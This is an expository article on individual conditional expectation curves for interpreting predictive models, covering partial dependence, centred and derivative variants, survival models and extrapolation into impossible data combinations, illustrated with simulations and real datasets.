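# Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves as explanations of models and as training constraints

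## What is an individual conditional expectation curve?

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is a graph of how a model's prediction for one individual changes when one input varies and all the other inputs stay at that individual's values. The individual can be any single row in a table of data, such as a patient or a house. People who build or audit predictive models usually draw one curve per row on the same axes to see how an input affects the predictions and whether the effect differs between individuals. The statisticians Alex Goldstein, Adam Kapelner, Justin Bleich and Emil Pitkin introduced the curves under this name in a 2013 preprint, which the *Journal of Computational and Graphical Statistics* published on 2 January 2015 as *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. Researchers have since also used the curves during training, to push a model toward curves of a desired shape.

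### The model as a function

Supervised learning fits a model to examples whose outcomes are already known. Each example is a row in a table, with an individual's inputs (age, blood pressure, whether the person smokes) and outcome (whether the person fell ill). However it works internally, the fitted model is a rule that takes a list of inputs and returns a prediction. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025), a paper about a software package for interpreting models, calls this rule the prediction function and writes it $f(\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ is the list of an individual's $d$ inputs. For a quantity such as a price, the prediction is a number in the same units; for a yes-or-no outcome, it is usually a probability.

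Some prediction functions are easy to understand. With $f(\mathbf{x}) = 2x_1 + 3x_2$, raising $x_1$ by one raises the prediction by two for everybody. A model made of several hundred decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, can also be written out in full, but nobody could tell from reading it what happens to the prediction when age goes up by ten years. Asashiba and colleagues call a model a black box when the correspondence between $\mathbf{x}$ and $f(\mathbf{x})$ is hard to understand in this way, so a model can be a black box even when its full definition is available.

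Even without seeing inside a black-box model, anyone who can run it can change an input, run it again and compare the two predictions. Methods that need nothing else are called "model-agnostic", and they work equally well on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a formula. ICE curves are one of the simplest of these methods.

### The average curve and the individual curve

The older tool is the partial dependence plot (PDP), which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, proposed for interpreting boosted trees and noted would serve for any black box. Pick one input and call it $x_S$. Call all the remaining inputs together $x_C$ (the C is for "complement"), and write $x_{Ci}$ for the values that individual $i$ has on them. With $N$ individuals in the data, the PDP is

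$$\bar f(x_S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_S, x_{Ci}).$$

To find the height of the curve at one value of $x_S$, we set the chosen input to that value for everyone in the data, leave their other inputs unchanged, and average the $N$ predictions. We then repeat this for the next value.

An ICE curve is what remains when the averaging is left out:

$$f_i(x_S) = f(x_S, x_{Ci}).$$

Here $f_i$ is the curve for individual $i$. The analyst varies $x_S$ over any chosen values and holds $x_{Ci}$ fixed. When $x_S$ equals individual $i$'s actual value, the curve gives the model's prediction for the real record. At every other value, it gives the prediction for a copy of that record with $x_S$ changed. The PDP is the pointwise average of the $N$ ICE curves.

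Whether the averaging loses anything depends on interactions. Two inputs interact in a model when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. Suppose the chosen input interacts with nothing, so that the prediction function is additive, $f(x_S, x_C) = g(x_S) + h(x_C)$. Moving individual $i$ from a value $a$ to a value $b$ then changes the prediction by

$$f_i(b) - f_i(a) = g(b) - g(a),$$

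and the index $i$ has vanished from the right-hand side. Everyone's prediction changes by the same amount, the ICE curves are parallel, and the PDP has the shape that all of them share. With interactions the right-hand side keeps its dependence on $i$, and the average may resemble nobody's curve. Friedman was aware of this. He recommended the average as a useful summary only where the dependence on the other inputs "is not too strong".

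### Computing the curves

*Ceteris Paribus Plots*, a textbook chapter, gives the recipe for one individual, and it needs no mathematics beyond substitution:

1. Choose the individual and the input to vary.
2. Choose a grid, meaning a list of $K$ values of that input, for instance equally spaced from the smallest value in the data to the largest.
3. Make $K$ copies of the individual's record and overwrite the chosen input with a different grid value in each.
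4. Run the model on every copy.
5. Plot the $K$ predictions against the grid values, join the points, and put a dot at the value the individual really has.

Repeating this for all $N$ individuals gives the full set of curves. If the input is categorical, the grid is the list of categories, and the plot uses bars or separate dots instead of a line.

*Ceteris-paribus Profiles*, a chapter of another online textbook, gives an example of an ICE curve for a categorical feature. The model is a random forest (an average over many decision trees) that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It gives a 0.246 probability of survival to a 47-year-old man who boarded at Cherbourg and travelled first class on a fare of 25. Changing only his class from first to second lowers the prediction to 0.054. The prediction is 0.100 for third class, 0.096 for engineering crew, 0.092 for restaurant staff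 and 0.454 for deck crew. These six predictions make up his ICE curve for class. The last is for a deck hand who paid a passenger's fare, which suggests that substitution can produce people unlike any in the data.

Computing ICE curves for one input takes $N \times K$ predictions, where $N$ is the number of individuals and $K$ is the number of grid values. The *partial_dependence* function in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, defaults to 100 equally spaced values between the input's 5th and 95th percentiles, which leaves out the thinly populated ends. For 1,000 individuals, that means 100,000 predictions. The original algorithm of Goldstein and colleagues uses the values that occur in the data as the grid, so $K$ equals $N$ and the same 1,000 individuals require a million predictions.

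A finer grid does not always make the curve more informative. *Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves*, the guide to the R package pdp, shows the start of one curve from a random forest that predicts house values in Boston. As the average number of rooms per dwelling rises from 3.56 to 4.08 over the first six grid values, the prediction for the first record stays at 24.08488. Trees split inputs at thresholds, so their predictions move in jumps, and grid points added between two jumps show no change.

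For most models, computing $N$ ICE curves takes no more computation than computing the PDP, because the PDP is an average of the same $N \times K$ predictions. Trees are the exception. Friedman described a shortcut for computing their PDPs without going through the data once for every grid value. The shortcut follows the tree from the top. Where the tree splits on the chosen input, it takes the branch that the grid value dictates. Where the tree splits on any other input, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of the training data that went down it. The height of the PDP is the weighted average of the values at the leaves it reaches. Because the shortcut doesn't use individual records, it cannot produce ICE curves, so scikit-learn uses the slower method whenever a user requests them.

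### An average that hides an effect

Goldstein and colleagues motivate the whole method with a simulated example, and since the true relationship is known, it is possible to check everything by hand. They drew 1,000 observations from

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\,\mathbb{1}[X_3 \ge 0] + \varepsilon.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[X_3 \ge 0]$ equals 1 when $X_3$ is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The three inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with standard deviation 1. They fitted a boosted tree model to these data, which is built by adding small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

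For someone with $X_3 \ge 0$, the indicator is 1, so the terms in $X_2$ add up to $-5X_2 + 10X_2 = 5X_2$ and the slope is +5. For someone with $X_3 < 0$, the indicator is 0, so the only term in $X_2$ is $-5X_2$ and the slope is −5. Since $X_3$ is as likely to be positive as negative, about half the individuals belong to each group. As an example without the noise, we can take A from the first group, with $X_1 = 0.5$ and $X_3 = 0.4$, and B from the second, with $X_1 = -0.5$ and $X_3 = -0.7$.

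| Value given to $X_2$ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curve of A: $0.1 + 5X_2$ | −4.9 | −2.4 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| ICE curve of B: $-0.1 - 5X_2$ | 4.9 | 2.4 | −0.1 | −2.6 | −5.1 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same thing happens with all 1,000 individuals. If a share $p$ of them has $X_3 \ge 0$, the average curve has slope $-5 + 10p$, which is zero when $p$ is one half. In a real sample, $p$ will differ slightly from one half. With 510 individuals on the positive side, the slope is 0.1, so the PDP rises by 0.2 over its full range, while each ICE curve rises or falls by 10. The fitted trees only approximate the true function, so the curves that Goldstein and colleagues plotted are more ragged than these straight lines, but they show the same pattern of a flat PDP on top of rising and falling curves that form a large X.

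The terms in $X_2$ account for about 89 percent of the variance of $Y$, and most of the rest is noise. An analyst who dropped $X_2$ from the model because its PDP is flat could then predict almost none of the variation in $Y$. The PDP for $X_3$ is also flat, because moving $X_3$ across zero changes the outcome by $10X_2$, which raises it for half the individuals and lowers it for the other half. Only $X_1$ has an average curve with a slope, which is 0.2, and $X_1$ has little effect on $Y$.

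Friedman wrote that the PDP completely describes an input's role when the model is additive or when it is multiplicative, meaning $f(x_S, x_C) = g(x_S)\,h(x_C)$. In the multiplicative case, the PDP equals $g(x_S)$ times the average of $h$, so it has the shape of $g$ unless that average is zero. If the average is zero, the PDP is zero everywhere, whatever $g$ is. Without the small term in $X_1$, the simulation above is such a product, where $g$ is $X_2$ and $h$ is +5 for half the people and −5 for the rest.

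This can also happen when the individual curves are not straight lines. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) has a synthetic example in which the individual curves are parabolas, some opening upward and some downward, whose mean is zero. Three kinds of model fitted to those data all gave a wide spread of ICE curves around a PDP close to zero. However, the paper criticizes ICE curves for revealing the hidden effect without indicating what structure produced it, such as whether the inputs combine by multiplication or in some other way. That criticism seems fair, because A and B plainly differ in the table above, but nothing in their two curves points to $X_3$ as the reason.

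### What the name means

In statistics, a "conditional expectation" is the average outcome given certain information. A model trained to minimise squared error estimates the average of $Y$ given all its inputs, so each point on individual $i$'s ICE curve estimates the average outcome for cases with that value of $x_S$ and with $i$'s values on every other input in the model.

An ICE curve shows how a model's prediction for one record changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed. This can differ greatly from the average outcome among people who have each value of that input, which the name might suggest. Suppose a model of yearly medical costs adds 20 dollars for each year of age and 1,000 dollars for each chronic condition, and people acquire one more condition per decade on average. The average prediction is then 1,200 dollars higher for 60-year-olds than for 50-year-olds, with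 200 from age and 1,000 from the extra condition. But the ICE curve of any particular 50-year-old rises by only 200 dollars between 50 and 60, because only age changes in the copies of the record. The PDP also rises by 200 dollars. Friedman considered averaging over the people who have each value but decided against it because the result mixes the input's own contribution with dependencies that come only from its association with other inputs.

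An ICE curve is individual only in that it depends on the person's $x_{Ci}$, so two people who agree on all the other inputs have the same curve, even if they differ in ways that nobody recorded. The curve also doesn't forecast what would happen to the person if the input changed. *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* illustrates this with a survival model for lung cancer patients. Varying the treatment input shows how the model's result would change, but finding out how survival would change requires a causal model.

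The main alternative name for an ICE curve is "ceteris paribus curve", from the Latin for "other things equal". Many authors prefer it, arguably with reason, because it describes the procedure and doesn't imply that the curve is an expectation. Asashiba and colleagues use it for the line for a single instance and keep "ICE plot" for a collection of these lines in one picture. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction. Others call the single line an ICE curve too, and the formula is the same under either name.

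### Where the method came from

Researchers were plotting a fitted model's response to one input at a time before the term "ICE curve" existed. Plate, Bert and colleagues (2000), in *Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network*, presented plots that show the effect of each input and how the network departs from a linear function, and that can help identify interactions. Their example was a network that predicted lung cancer risk from smoking and drinking. They pointed out that the method uses only inputs and outputs, so it would work for any predictive model.

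Friedman came closer still a year later. In two sentences near the end of his paper's section on partial dependence, he suggested, as an extra check, picking a few individuals at random from the training data, computing the function of $x_S$ with the other inputs set to each individual's values, and comparing the results with the average to judge how much they vary. Those functions are ICE curves, though he didn't call them that.

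Goldstein and colleagues made individual curves the main display rather than an occasional check. They plotted the curves for the whole dataset, added versions that start from a common point or show slopes, and devised a visual test for whether an apparent interaction could have arisen by chance in fitting. They also released an R package that is still maintained. Version 1.2 of Goldstein, Kapelner and Bleich's *ICEbox* (2026) came out on 12 January 2026.

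## How are the curves drawn and read?

Analysts draw ICE curves in three ways, all from the same set of predictions. Raw curves plot the predictions, centred curves (c-ICE) plot how far each prediction has moved from a common starting point, and derivative curves (d-ICE) plot the slope of each raw curve. Goldstein and colleagues drew all three for one model of house prices, which makes it easy to see what each adds.

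Their data describe census tracts around Boston, and the model is a random forest that predicts the median home price in a tract. They varied the age of the homes, which they describe as the average age in the tract. The dataset's documentation instead defines this input as the percentage of homes built before 1940, so a value of 60 means 60 percent, not 60 years.

### Raw curves

A raw curve has a height, which is the prediction in its own units, and a shape. In the Boston plot, the PDP for age is nearly flat, perhaps falling slightly as the homes get older, while some of the individual curves rise. It is hard to see much more because tracts differ in many things besides the age of their homes, so the curves start at very different heights. On an axis that covers prices from 5,000 to 50,000 dollars, a curve that rises by 3,000 dollars looks much like one that falls by the same amount.

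Sometimes, though, the heights of the curves matter. *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, shows raw curves from a random forest that predicts a woman's probability of cervical cancer. For most women, the prediction rises at around age 50, as it does in the PDP. For a few, the predicted probability is already above 0.4 at a young age and changes little after that. Centring the curves would still show that some are flat, but it would hide that the flat ones belong to the women at highest predicted risk.

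A raw plot also lets a reader compare one person with everyone else. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, fitted a random forest to 1,189 heart disease records and drew one patient's curves in red over the others. One of their inputs, "oldpeak", measures how far a segment of the electrocardiogram drops during exercise. The PDP for oldpeak rises from its lowest point at the left end. The individual curves separate around zero, where some are U-shaped, meaning the predicted risk falls before it rises, and others keep going in one direction. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that such differences can also come from noise or overfitting.

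### Centred curves

To compare changes instead of levels, the analyst picks a reference value $x^*$ of the input and subtracts from each curve its own height at that value:

$$f_i^{\text{cent}}(x_S) = f_i(x_S) - f_i(x^*) = f(x_S, x_{Ci}) - f(x^*, x_{Ci}).$$

The height of a c-ICE curve at $x_S$ is the change in individual $i$'s prediction when the input moves from $x^*$ to $x_S$, so every curve is zero at $x^*$. In the simulated example with the X-shaped plot, the raw curve of A was $0.1 + 5X_2$. With $x^* = -1$, the centred curve of A is $5(X_2 + 1)$, which rises from 0 to 10, and the centred curve of B is $-5(X_2 + 1)$, which falls from 0 to −10. Centring removes the constants 0.1 and −0.1, which came from $X_1$.

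Goldstein and colleagues centred the Boston curves at the lowest age in the data, so the curves all start at zero and fan out. Going from the newest to the oldest homes raises the predicted price for some tracts and lowers it for others, by up to about 14 percent of the range of observed prices, or roughly 6,300 dollars. The PDP runs nearly flat through the middle of the curves.

They recommend the minimum or the maximum of the input as the reference, because the height of a curve at the opposite end is then the total change over the whole range. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) instead anchors the curves at the centre or mean of the inputs, so that they show departures from a typical design. The choice matters because a single prediction fixes the position of each centred curve. If the model's prediction for some tract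 is 2,000 dollars too high at $x^*$, the rest of that tract's c-ICE curve will be 2,000 dollars too low. Data are often scarce and predictions unreliable at the minimum, so a slightly higher value, such as the 5th percentile, can be a safer reference.

The units of the vertical axis also need checking. The 14 percent above is a fraction of the outcome's range, but centred plots in the current version of the ICEbox software have, by default, a second axis in standard deviations of the fitted values (Goldstein, Kapelner and Bleich, 2026, *Package {ICEbox}*, the software's manual). A curve that ends at 0.5 on that axis has moved by half a standard deviation, which is usually much less than half the range.

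### Derivative curves

A d-ICE curve plots the slope of an ICE curve at each value of the input:

$$f_i'(x_S) = \frac{\partial f(x_S, x_{Ci})}{\partial x_S}.$$

Below the slopes, Goldstein and colleagues draw a second panel with their standard deviation across individuals,

$$s(x_S) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i'(x_S) - \bar f'(x_S)\right)^2},$$

where $\bar f'$ is the average slope, which is also the slope of the PDP. For A the slope is +5 at every value of $X_2$, and for B it is −5. With about half of the 1,000 individuals in each group, the average slope is close to 0 and the standard deviation is close to 5 everywhere. A large standard deviation next to an average slope near zero is the numerical form of a PDP that hides an effect.

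In the Boston data, the d-ICE plot also shows where along the age axis the tracts' curves diverge. The slopes are all close to zero until an age value of about 60, after which some are positive and others negative. The c-ICE plot contains the same information, but it is hard to see where a few hundred overlapping lines begin to diverge.

The predictions of a random forest move in jumps, so the exact slope of an ICE curve is zero almost everywhere and doesn't exist at the jumps. Goldstein and colleagues therefore smoothed each curve before measuring its slope. Molnar writes that d-ICE plots take a long time to compute and calls them "rather impractical". Version 1.2 of *ICEbox* defaults to a Savitzky-Golay filter, which slides a window along the grid, fits a quadratic curve to the points inside it and takes the slope of that curve. The manual describes the older smoother as much slower.

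Precision matters as well as speed, as the plots for $X_3$ in the same simulation illustrate. In the true function, $X_3$ matters only when it crosses zero. In Goldstein and colleagues' d-ICE plot, the slopes vary widely only where $X_3$ is between −0.025 and 0.025, and their standard deviation peaks near $X_3 = 0$. This interval, which they call a region of interaction, covers 2.5 percent of the input's range and should contain about 25 of the 1,000 observations, so the method located the threshold very precisely.

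The software's current default would probably blur the jump at $X_3 = 0$. The Savitzky-Golay window covers 30 percent of the grid, or about 0.6 for $X_3$, so the jump would affect the estimated slopes from roughly −0.3 to 0.3. A narrower window would be better for finding sharp thresholds, although the slopes would be noisier.

### Parallel curves and additive models

If the prediction function is additive, $g(x_S) + h(x_C)$, the raw ICE curves are parallel. Centring removes $h(x_{Ci})$ and leaves $g(x_S) - g(x^*)$ for every observation, so the c-ICE curves coincide. Every curve has the derivative $g'(x_S)$, so the d-ICE curves also coincide, and the standard deviation plotted below them is zero.

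How far can we reason in the other direction, from parallel curves to the absence of interactions? Suppose that the vertical gap between any two curves is constant. Take one individual as a baseline and write $x_{C0}$ for that person's other inputs. A constant gap means that the difference from the baseline curve can be measured at $x^*$ just as well as at $x_S$, so

$$f(x_S, x_C) = f(x_S, x_{C0}) + \left[f(x^*, x_C) - f(x^*, x_{C0})\right].$$

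The first term depends only on $x_S$ and the bracket only on $x_C$, so the function is additive. Parallel curves are therefore equivalent to additivity if they are parallel for every possible combination of the other inputs, but a real plot covers only the individuals in the data. Parallel curves also rule out only interactions that involve the input on the horizontal axis. For example, with $f(\mathbf{x}) = x_1 + x_2x_3$, the curves for $x_1$ are parallel even though $x_2$ and $x_3$ interact.

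A PDP can't reveal any of this, whatever its shape. For any model, with any interactions, we can build a second model that predicts the height of the first one's PDP for everyone. The second model is additive because it ignores $x_C$, and its PDP is identical to the first one's. For instance, the flat PDP for $X_2$ in the simulation is also the PDP of a model that doesn't use $X_2$.

Goldstein and colleagues tried out the additive case on 1,000 simulated observations from

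$$Y = X_1^2 + X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1 and noise of standard deviation 1. They fitted a generalised additive model, which adds up smooth curves estimated from the data, and deliberately included a term in the product $X_1X_2$ that the true function lacks. The model was thus free to fit an interaction that wasn't there. In the true function, someone with $X_2 = 0.5$ has a curve exactly one unit above that of someone with $X_2 = -0.5$, and both have slope $2X_1$. The fitted curves came out as similar parabolas shifted up or down, and the d-ICE lines varied little, so the superfluous term had contributed little to the predictions. The check is useful because the formula of the fitted model allowed for an interaction, and only the curves showed how small it was.

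Given the proof above, the objection in *Beyond Additive Decompositions* that ICE curves do not indicate a model's structure is too strong for additive functions. Multiplication leaves a visible trace as well. If $f(x_S, x_C) = g(x_S)\,h(x_C)$, then the centred curve of individual $i$ is

$$h(x_{Ci})\left[g(x_S) - g(x^*)\right],$$

so all the c-ICE curves are copies of one shape, stretched, shrunk or turned upside down. The upward and downward parabolas in that paper's own synthetic example fit this description. But an analyst has to know what to look for, and interactions that are neither additive nor multiplicative have no such simple signature.

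### Colouring by a second input

When the curves reveal an interaction, colouring each person's curve by the value of a second input can help the analyst find the other input involved. If the colours separate the rising curves from the falling ones, the second input may be the one involved. In the simulation, colouring the curves for $X_2$ by whether $X_3$ is at least zero would separate the two arms of the X, while colouring them by $X_1$ would leave the colours mixed in both arms. *ICEbox* gives each value its own colour when the second input has ten or fewer distinct values, and otherwise shades the curves from light to dark.

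For the Boston data, Goldstein and colleagues coloured a tract's curve red if its homes had more rooms on average than the median tract and blue otherwise. As the age of the homes increases, the predicted price tends to rise in the red tracts and fall in the blue ones. The PDP is flat because the two groups are about equally large and their opposite trends cancel out when averaged.

The forest may be relying on an input other than the number of rooms for this. Tracts with larger homes differ from other tracts in many ways, including residents' income, and any input closely related to the number of rooms would separate the curves about as well. Colouring the curves can therefore rule out an input more easily than it can confirm one.

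The same paper has a clearer example of an average that describes one group and misdescribes another. It uses data on about 5,000 Portuguese white wines, each with 11 chemical measurements and a quality score, which is the median of three tasters' blind ratings. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a small neural network and varied the pH, which is higher for less acidic wines. The PDP rises in a straight line, so on average the model predicts better scores for less acidic wines. When they coloured the c-ICE curves by alcohol content, they found that this trend held for the stronger wines. For many of the weaker ones, the predicted score falls as pH rises and turns upward only at high pH, where the data contain no weak wines.

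Over the full range of pH, the total change in predicted score differs among wines by about 2.4 points, or roughly 40 percent of the dataset's score range of 3 to 9. In the d-ICE plot, the slopes differ most at low pH, where they are mostly positive for strong wines and mostly negative for weak ones. These plots describe one fitted network, however, and the paper's own visual test gave only modest evidence that the interaction exists in the wines themselves.

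The third dataset has 332 Pima Indians, of whom 109 had diabetes. A random forest with seven inputs misclassified 22 percent of them, whereas always predicting "no diabetes" would misclassify 33 percent. The PDP rises with the thickness of the skin fold at the triceps, a rough measure of obesity, but many individual curves are flat at high thickness and others climb much more than the average. The standard deviation of the slopes is largest just above a thickness of 30. Colouring the curves by age showed that the steepest climbs belong mainly to younger people, few or none of whom have such thick skin folds, so these climbs are extrapolations.

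Doctors and health researchers now use the same displays on much larger datasets. Hill, Jonsson and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering nonlinear patterns in time-sensitive prehospital breathing emergencies*, analysed 132,395 ambulance missions in Stockholm for callers with breathing problems. Their boosted tree model estimated the probability that the crew would put the patient in one of the two most urgent categories on arrival. Short response times generally went with high probabilities, as one would expect if dispatchers send the fastest help to the sickest callers. ICE curves grouped by age and sex showed that the pattern changes for long waits. The probability started to rise again after about two hours for patients over 60, and rose almost linearly for younger men.

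An average over all callers could not have shown which groups this rise concerns. Hill and colleagues suggest that dispatchers check again on low-priority callers who have waited a long time, especially older ones. The idea is reasonable to test, but the evidence for it is thin. The model separates urgent from other cases only modestly, with an area under the curve of 0.66 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and it had no information about other illnesses. Unlike the ICE curves, the paper's scatterplots of real cases show the probability for over-60s rising as the wait approaches two hours and falling afterwards.

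### The scale of the predictions

Whether curves are parallel depends on the scale of the vertical axis. For the diabetes data, Goldstein and colleagues plotted log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of the probability $p$. Suppose a model is additive in log-odds and a change in one input adds 1 to everyone's log-odds. A person who starts at a probability of 0.50 moves to about 0.73, and one who starts at 0.05 moves to about 0.13. Their curves are parallel in log-odds but not in probability, where one rises by 0.23 and the other by 0.08.

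Both plots are correct. On the probability scale, the input makes more difference to the first person, which may be what a doctor wants to know. But diverging probability curves don't show that the model contains an interaction term, because linear logistic regression without interaction terms produces them too.

### Survival models

The choice of scale becomes more troublesome when a model predicts how long it will take until an event such as death or a relapse. These survival models return a whole function for each individual, $S(t \mid \mathbf{x})$, which is the probability that the event has not happened by time $t$. An ICE curve then has a time axis as well as an input axis. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, set out the definition formally. In the notation used here, the ICE and c-ICE versions are

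$$f_i(t, x_S) = S(t \mid x_S, x_{Ci}), \qquad f_i^{\text{cent}}(t, x_S) = S(t \mid x_S, x_{Ci}) - S(t \mid x^*, x_{Ci}).$$

Each grid value yields a full survival curve for each individual, so $N$ individuals, $K$ grid values and $T$ time points require $N \times K \times T$ predictions. For an input with two values, such as treated and untreated, Langbein and colleagues put time on the horizontal axis and draw two lines per patient in different colours. Centring on "untreated" leaves one line per patient, whose height at each time is the change in the predicted chance of surviving to that time if the record says "treated" instead. Differences between patients' lines at the same time suggest interactions, and a line that changes direction over time suggests an effect that varies with time.

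They tested this on 3,000 simulated patients followed for up to five years. The treatment helps at first and harms later, as an effective but very invasive therapy might. They fitted a random survival forest and a Cox model, the standard statistical model for such data. Only the forest's centred curves started above zero and later dropped below it.

The Cox model could not have reproduced this pattern, for a reason that is visible in its formula,

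$$S(t \mid \mathbf{x}) = S_0(t)^{\exp(b_1x_1 + \dots + b_dx_d)},$$

where $S_0$ is a baseline survival curve and the $b$'s are estimated coefficients. Treatment multiplies the exponent by a constant. If the constant is below 1, the treated curve lies above the untreated one at every time, and if it is above 1, the treated curve lies below. The centred curve of a Cox model therefore stays on one side of zero for every patient, however strongly the data point to a reversal.

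Langbein and colleagues also propose a simpler version, ICE-T, which averages each survival curve over time to give one number per grid value, so the plot looks like an ordinary ICE plot. Averaging can hide opposing effects. In the simulation above, the early benefit and the later harm would partly cancel.

Langbein and colleagues used records of 686 breast cancer patients, 299 of whom had a relapse or died. They varied hormonal therapy and plotted centred curves for 100 randomly chosen patients to keep the plot legible. In both a Cox model and a random survival forest, therapy raises the average predicted probability of being alive without a relapse by between 0 and 0.1, and the gain grows over time. The individual curves differ somewhat in both models, which they take as a sign of low to moderate interaction between therapy and the other inputs.

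For the Cox model, that reading needs a qualification. The formula above has no interaction terms, so the differences between patients can come only from the conversion into survival probabilities. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, prove the general point: a Cox model without interactions, fitted to independent inputs, still shows interactions on the survival scale. To see how large they can be, suppose that therapy multiplies the hazard, the momentary risk of the event, by 0.7 for everyone:

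| | Low-risk patient | Medium-risk patient | High-risk patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival probability without therapy | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Survival probability with therapy | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| Change | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.07 |

The gain for the medium-risk patient is four times as large as for the low-risk patient, although the model multiplies both patients' hazards by the same factor. An analyst can plot $\log(-\log S)$ instead of $S$ to see whether a model's treatment effect on the hazard differs between patients. On this scale, all three patients in the example move by the same amount, $\log 0.7 \approx -0.36$. Any Cox model without interaction terms gives parallel curves on this scale.

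## When do the curves describe cases that cannot exist?

The method for computing an ICE curve does not check whether the altered copies of a record could be real cases. For example, a Titanic deck hand who paid a passenger's fare probably could not have existed.

Impossible copies become common when inputs are correlated, because an ICE curve changes one input while holding the others fixed. Height and weight are closely related, so tracing a tall man's curve down to low weights can produce the two-metre person weighing less than 10 kg that Delcaillau, Ly and colleagues (2022) describe in *Model Transparency and Interpretability*. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

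With some physical measurements, most of the copies may be impossible. *Gaussian perturbation interpretability for regression techniques to understand retrieval black-boxes* (2026) gives an example from atmospheric spectra, where each input is the measurement at one wavelength. A very high value at 4.3 micrometres occurs only in atmospheres dominated by carbon dioxide, where the values at 4.2 and 4.4 are also high. Raising the 4.3 value alone gives a spectrum that no atmosphere produces.

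A combination of inputs can be missing from the training data without being a problem. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) contrasts a person who has five million pets with one who earns 29,000 euros and has four pets. Neither is in the training data, but the second could easily exist, and people build models to make predictions for such cases. A prediction is an extrapolation when the combination of inputs is unlike any in the training data. The data then hardly constrain the prediction, which depends mostly on how that type of model behaves far from the training data.

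### A quadrant with no data

Goldstein and colleagues built a simulation to show this. They drew 1,000 observations from

$$Y = 10X_1^2 + \mathbb{1}[X_2 \ge 0] + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and both inputs lie between −1 and 1. A third of the observations, on average, have two negative inputs, a third have only $X_1$ positive, and a third have only $X_2$ positive. None has both positive.

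The ICE curves for $X_1$ come from a random forest. Every observation with a positive $X_2$ has a negative $X_1$, so the right half of its curve lies in the quadrant with no data, where both variables are positive. The curves still rise there, roughly in proportion to $X_1^2$.

The way trees work suggests that the forest's curve rises in the gap because the forest averages the outcomes of real records nearby, not because it has extended the parabola. Take the point $X_1 = 0.8$, $X_2 = 0.5$. A tree that splits on $X_1$ first groups this point with real records whose $X_1$ is near 0.8. These all have a negative $X_2$ and outcomes near $10 \times 0.64 = 6.4$. A tree that splits on $X_2$ near zero first groups the point with records that have a positive $X_2$ and a negative $X_1$. The closest of these have $X_1$ just below zero and outcomes near 1. The forest averages both kinds of tree, so its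 curve rises but probably stays below the 7.4 that the formula gives.

The formula does rise in the empty quadrant, so the curves are right about the direction, but the data could not have shown this. If the formula had an exception that made $Y$ zero whenever both inputs were positive, no observation would change. The forest and its curves would therefore be the same, but the right half of those curves would be badly wrong.

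### Marking the observed values

To address this, Goldstein and colleagues marked each individual's actual value with a dot on its curve. They also coloured the curves by whether $X_2$ was positive. On the curves with positive $X_2$, no dot lies to the right of zero, so a reader can see that no data support the right half of those curves. They add that different algorithms will probably extrapolate differently, and that the plots can help an analyst choose an algorithm whose extrapolation suits the application.

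The gap is visible in the dots only because of the colouring. On the full plot without colours, the dots cover the whole range of $X_1$, since the observations with negative $X_2$ fill both halves. An analyst with 30 inputs would have to guess which one to colour by, and a gap that depends on three or four inputs together might not be visible under any single colouring. The dots also don't show how far from its dot a curve can be trusted.

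Padmanabhan and colleagues sensibly advise keeping interpretation within the bounds of the observed data, but checking one input at a time isn't enough. In the simulation, 0.5 is an ordinary value for $X_1$ and for $X_2$, but no observation comes close to having 0.5 for both. Cutting the grid at the 5th and 95th percentiles doesn't exclude this combination.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, suggest a stricter approach, drawing each curve solid only over values that are plausible given that individual's other inputs. They could calculate this range in their simulation because they had chosen the distribution of the inputs. With real data, an analyst would have to estimate the distribution of the plotted input given the others, which can be as hard as building the original model.

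They also warn against averaging only the solid parts of the curves, because the average would then include different people at different values. In the earlier example of medical costs, the people averaged at age 50 would mostly have fewer chronic conditions than those averaged at age 60. Between those ages, the average would rise by something like 1,200 dollars instead of 200, and the cost of the extra condition would look like an effect of age.

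### How flexible models fill the gaps

Hooker and Mentch also examined what models do away from the data. They generated 200 records with two inputs correlated at 0.9 and an outcome that depended only on the first input, $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the fitted models.

Near the data, the random forests' predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$, as they should. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, the predictions depended on both inputs, because some trees reach the corner by splitting on $x_1$ and others by splitting on $x_2$. As a result, $x_2$ appeared to affect the outcome when it did not. The neural networks' predictions in the corners varied widely from one fit to the next, so two analysts with equally good samples could draw very different curves.

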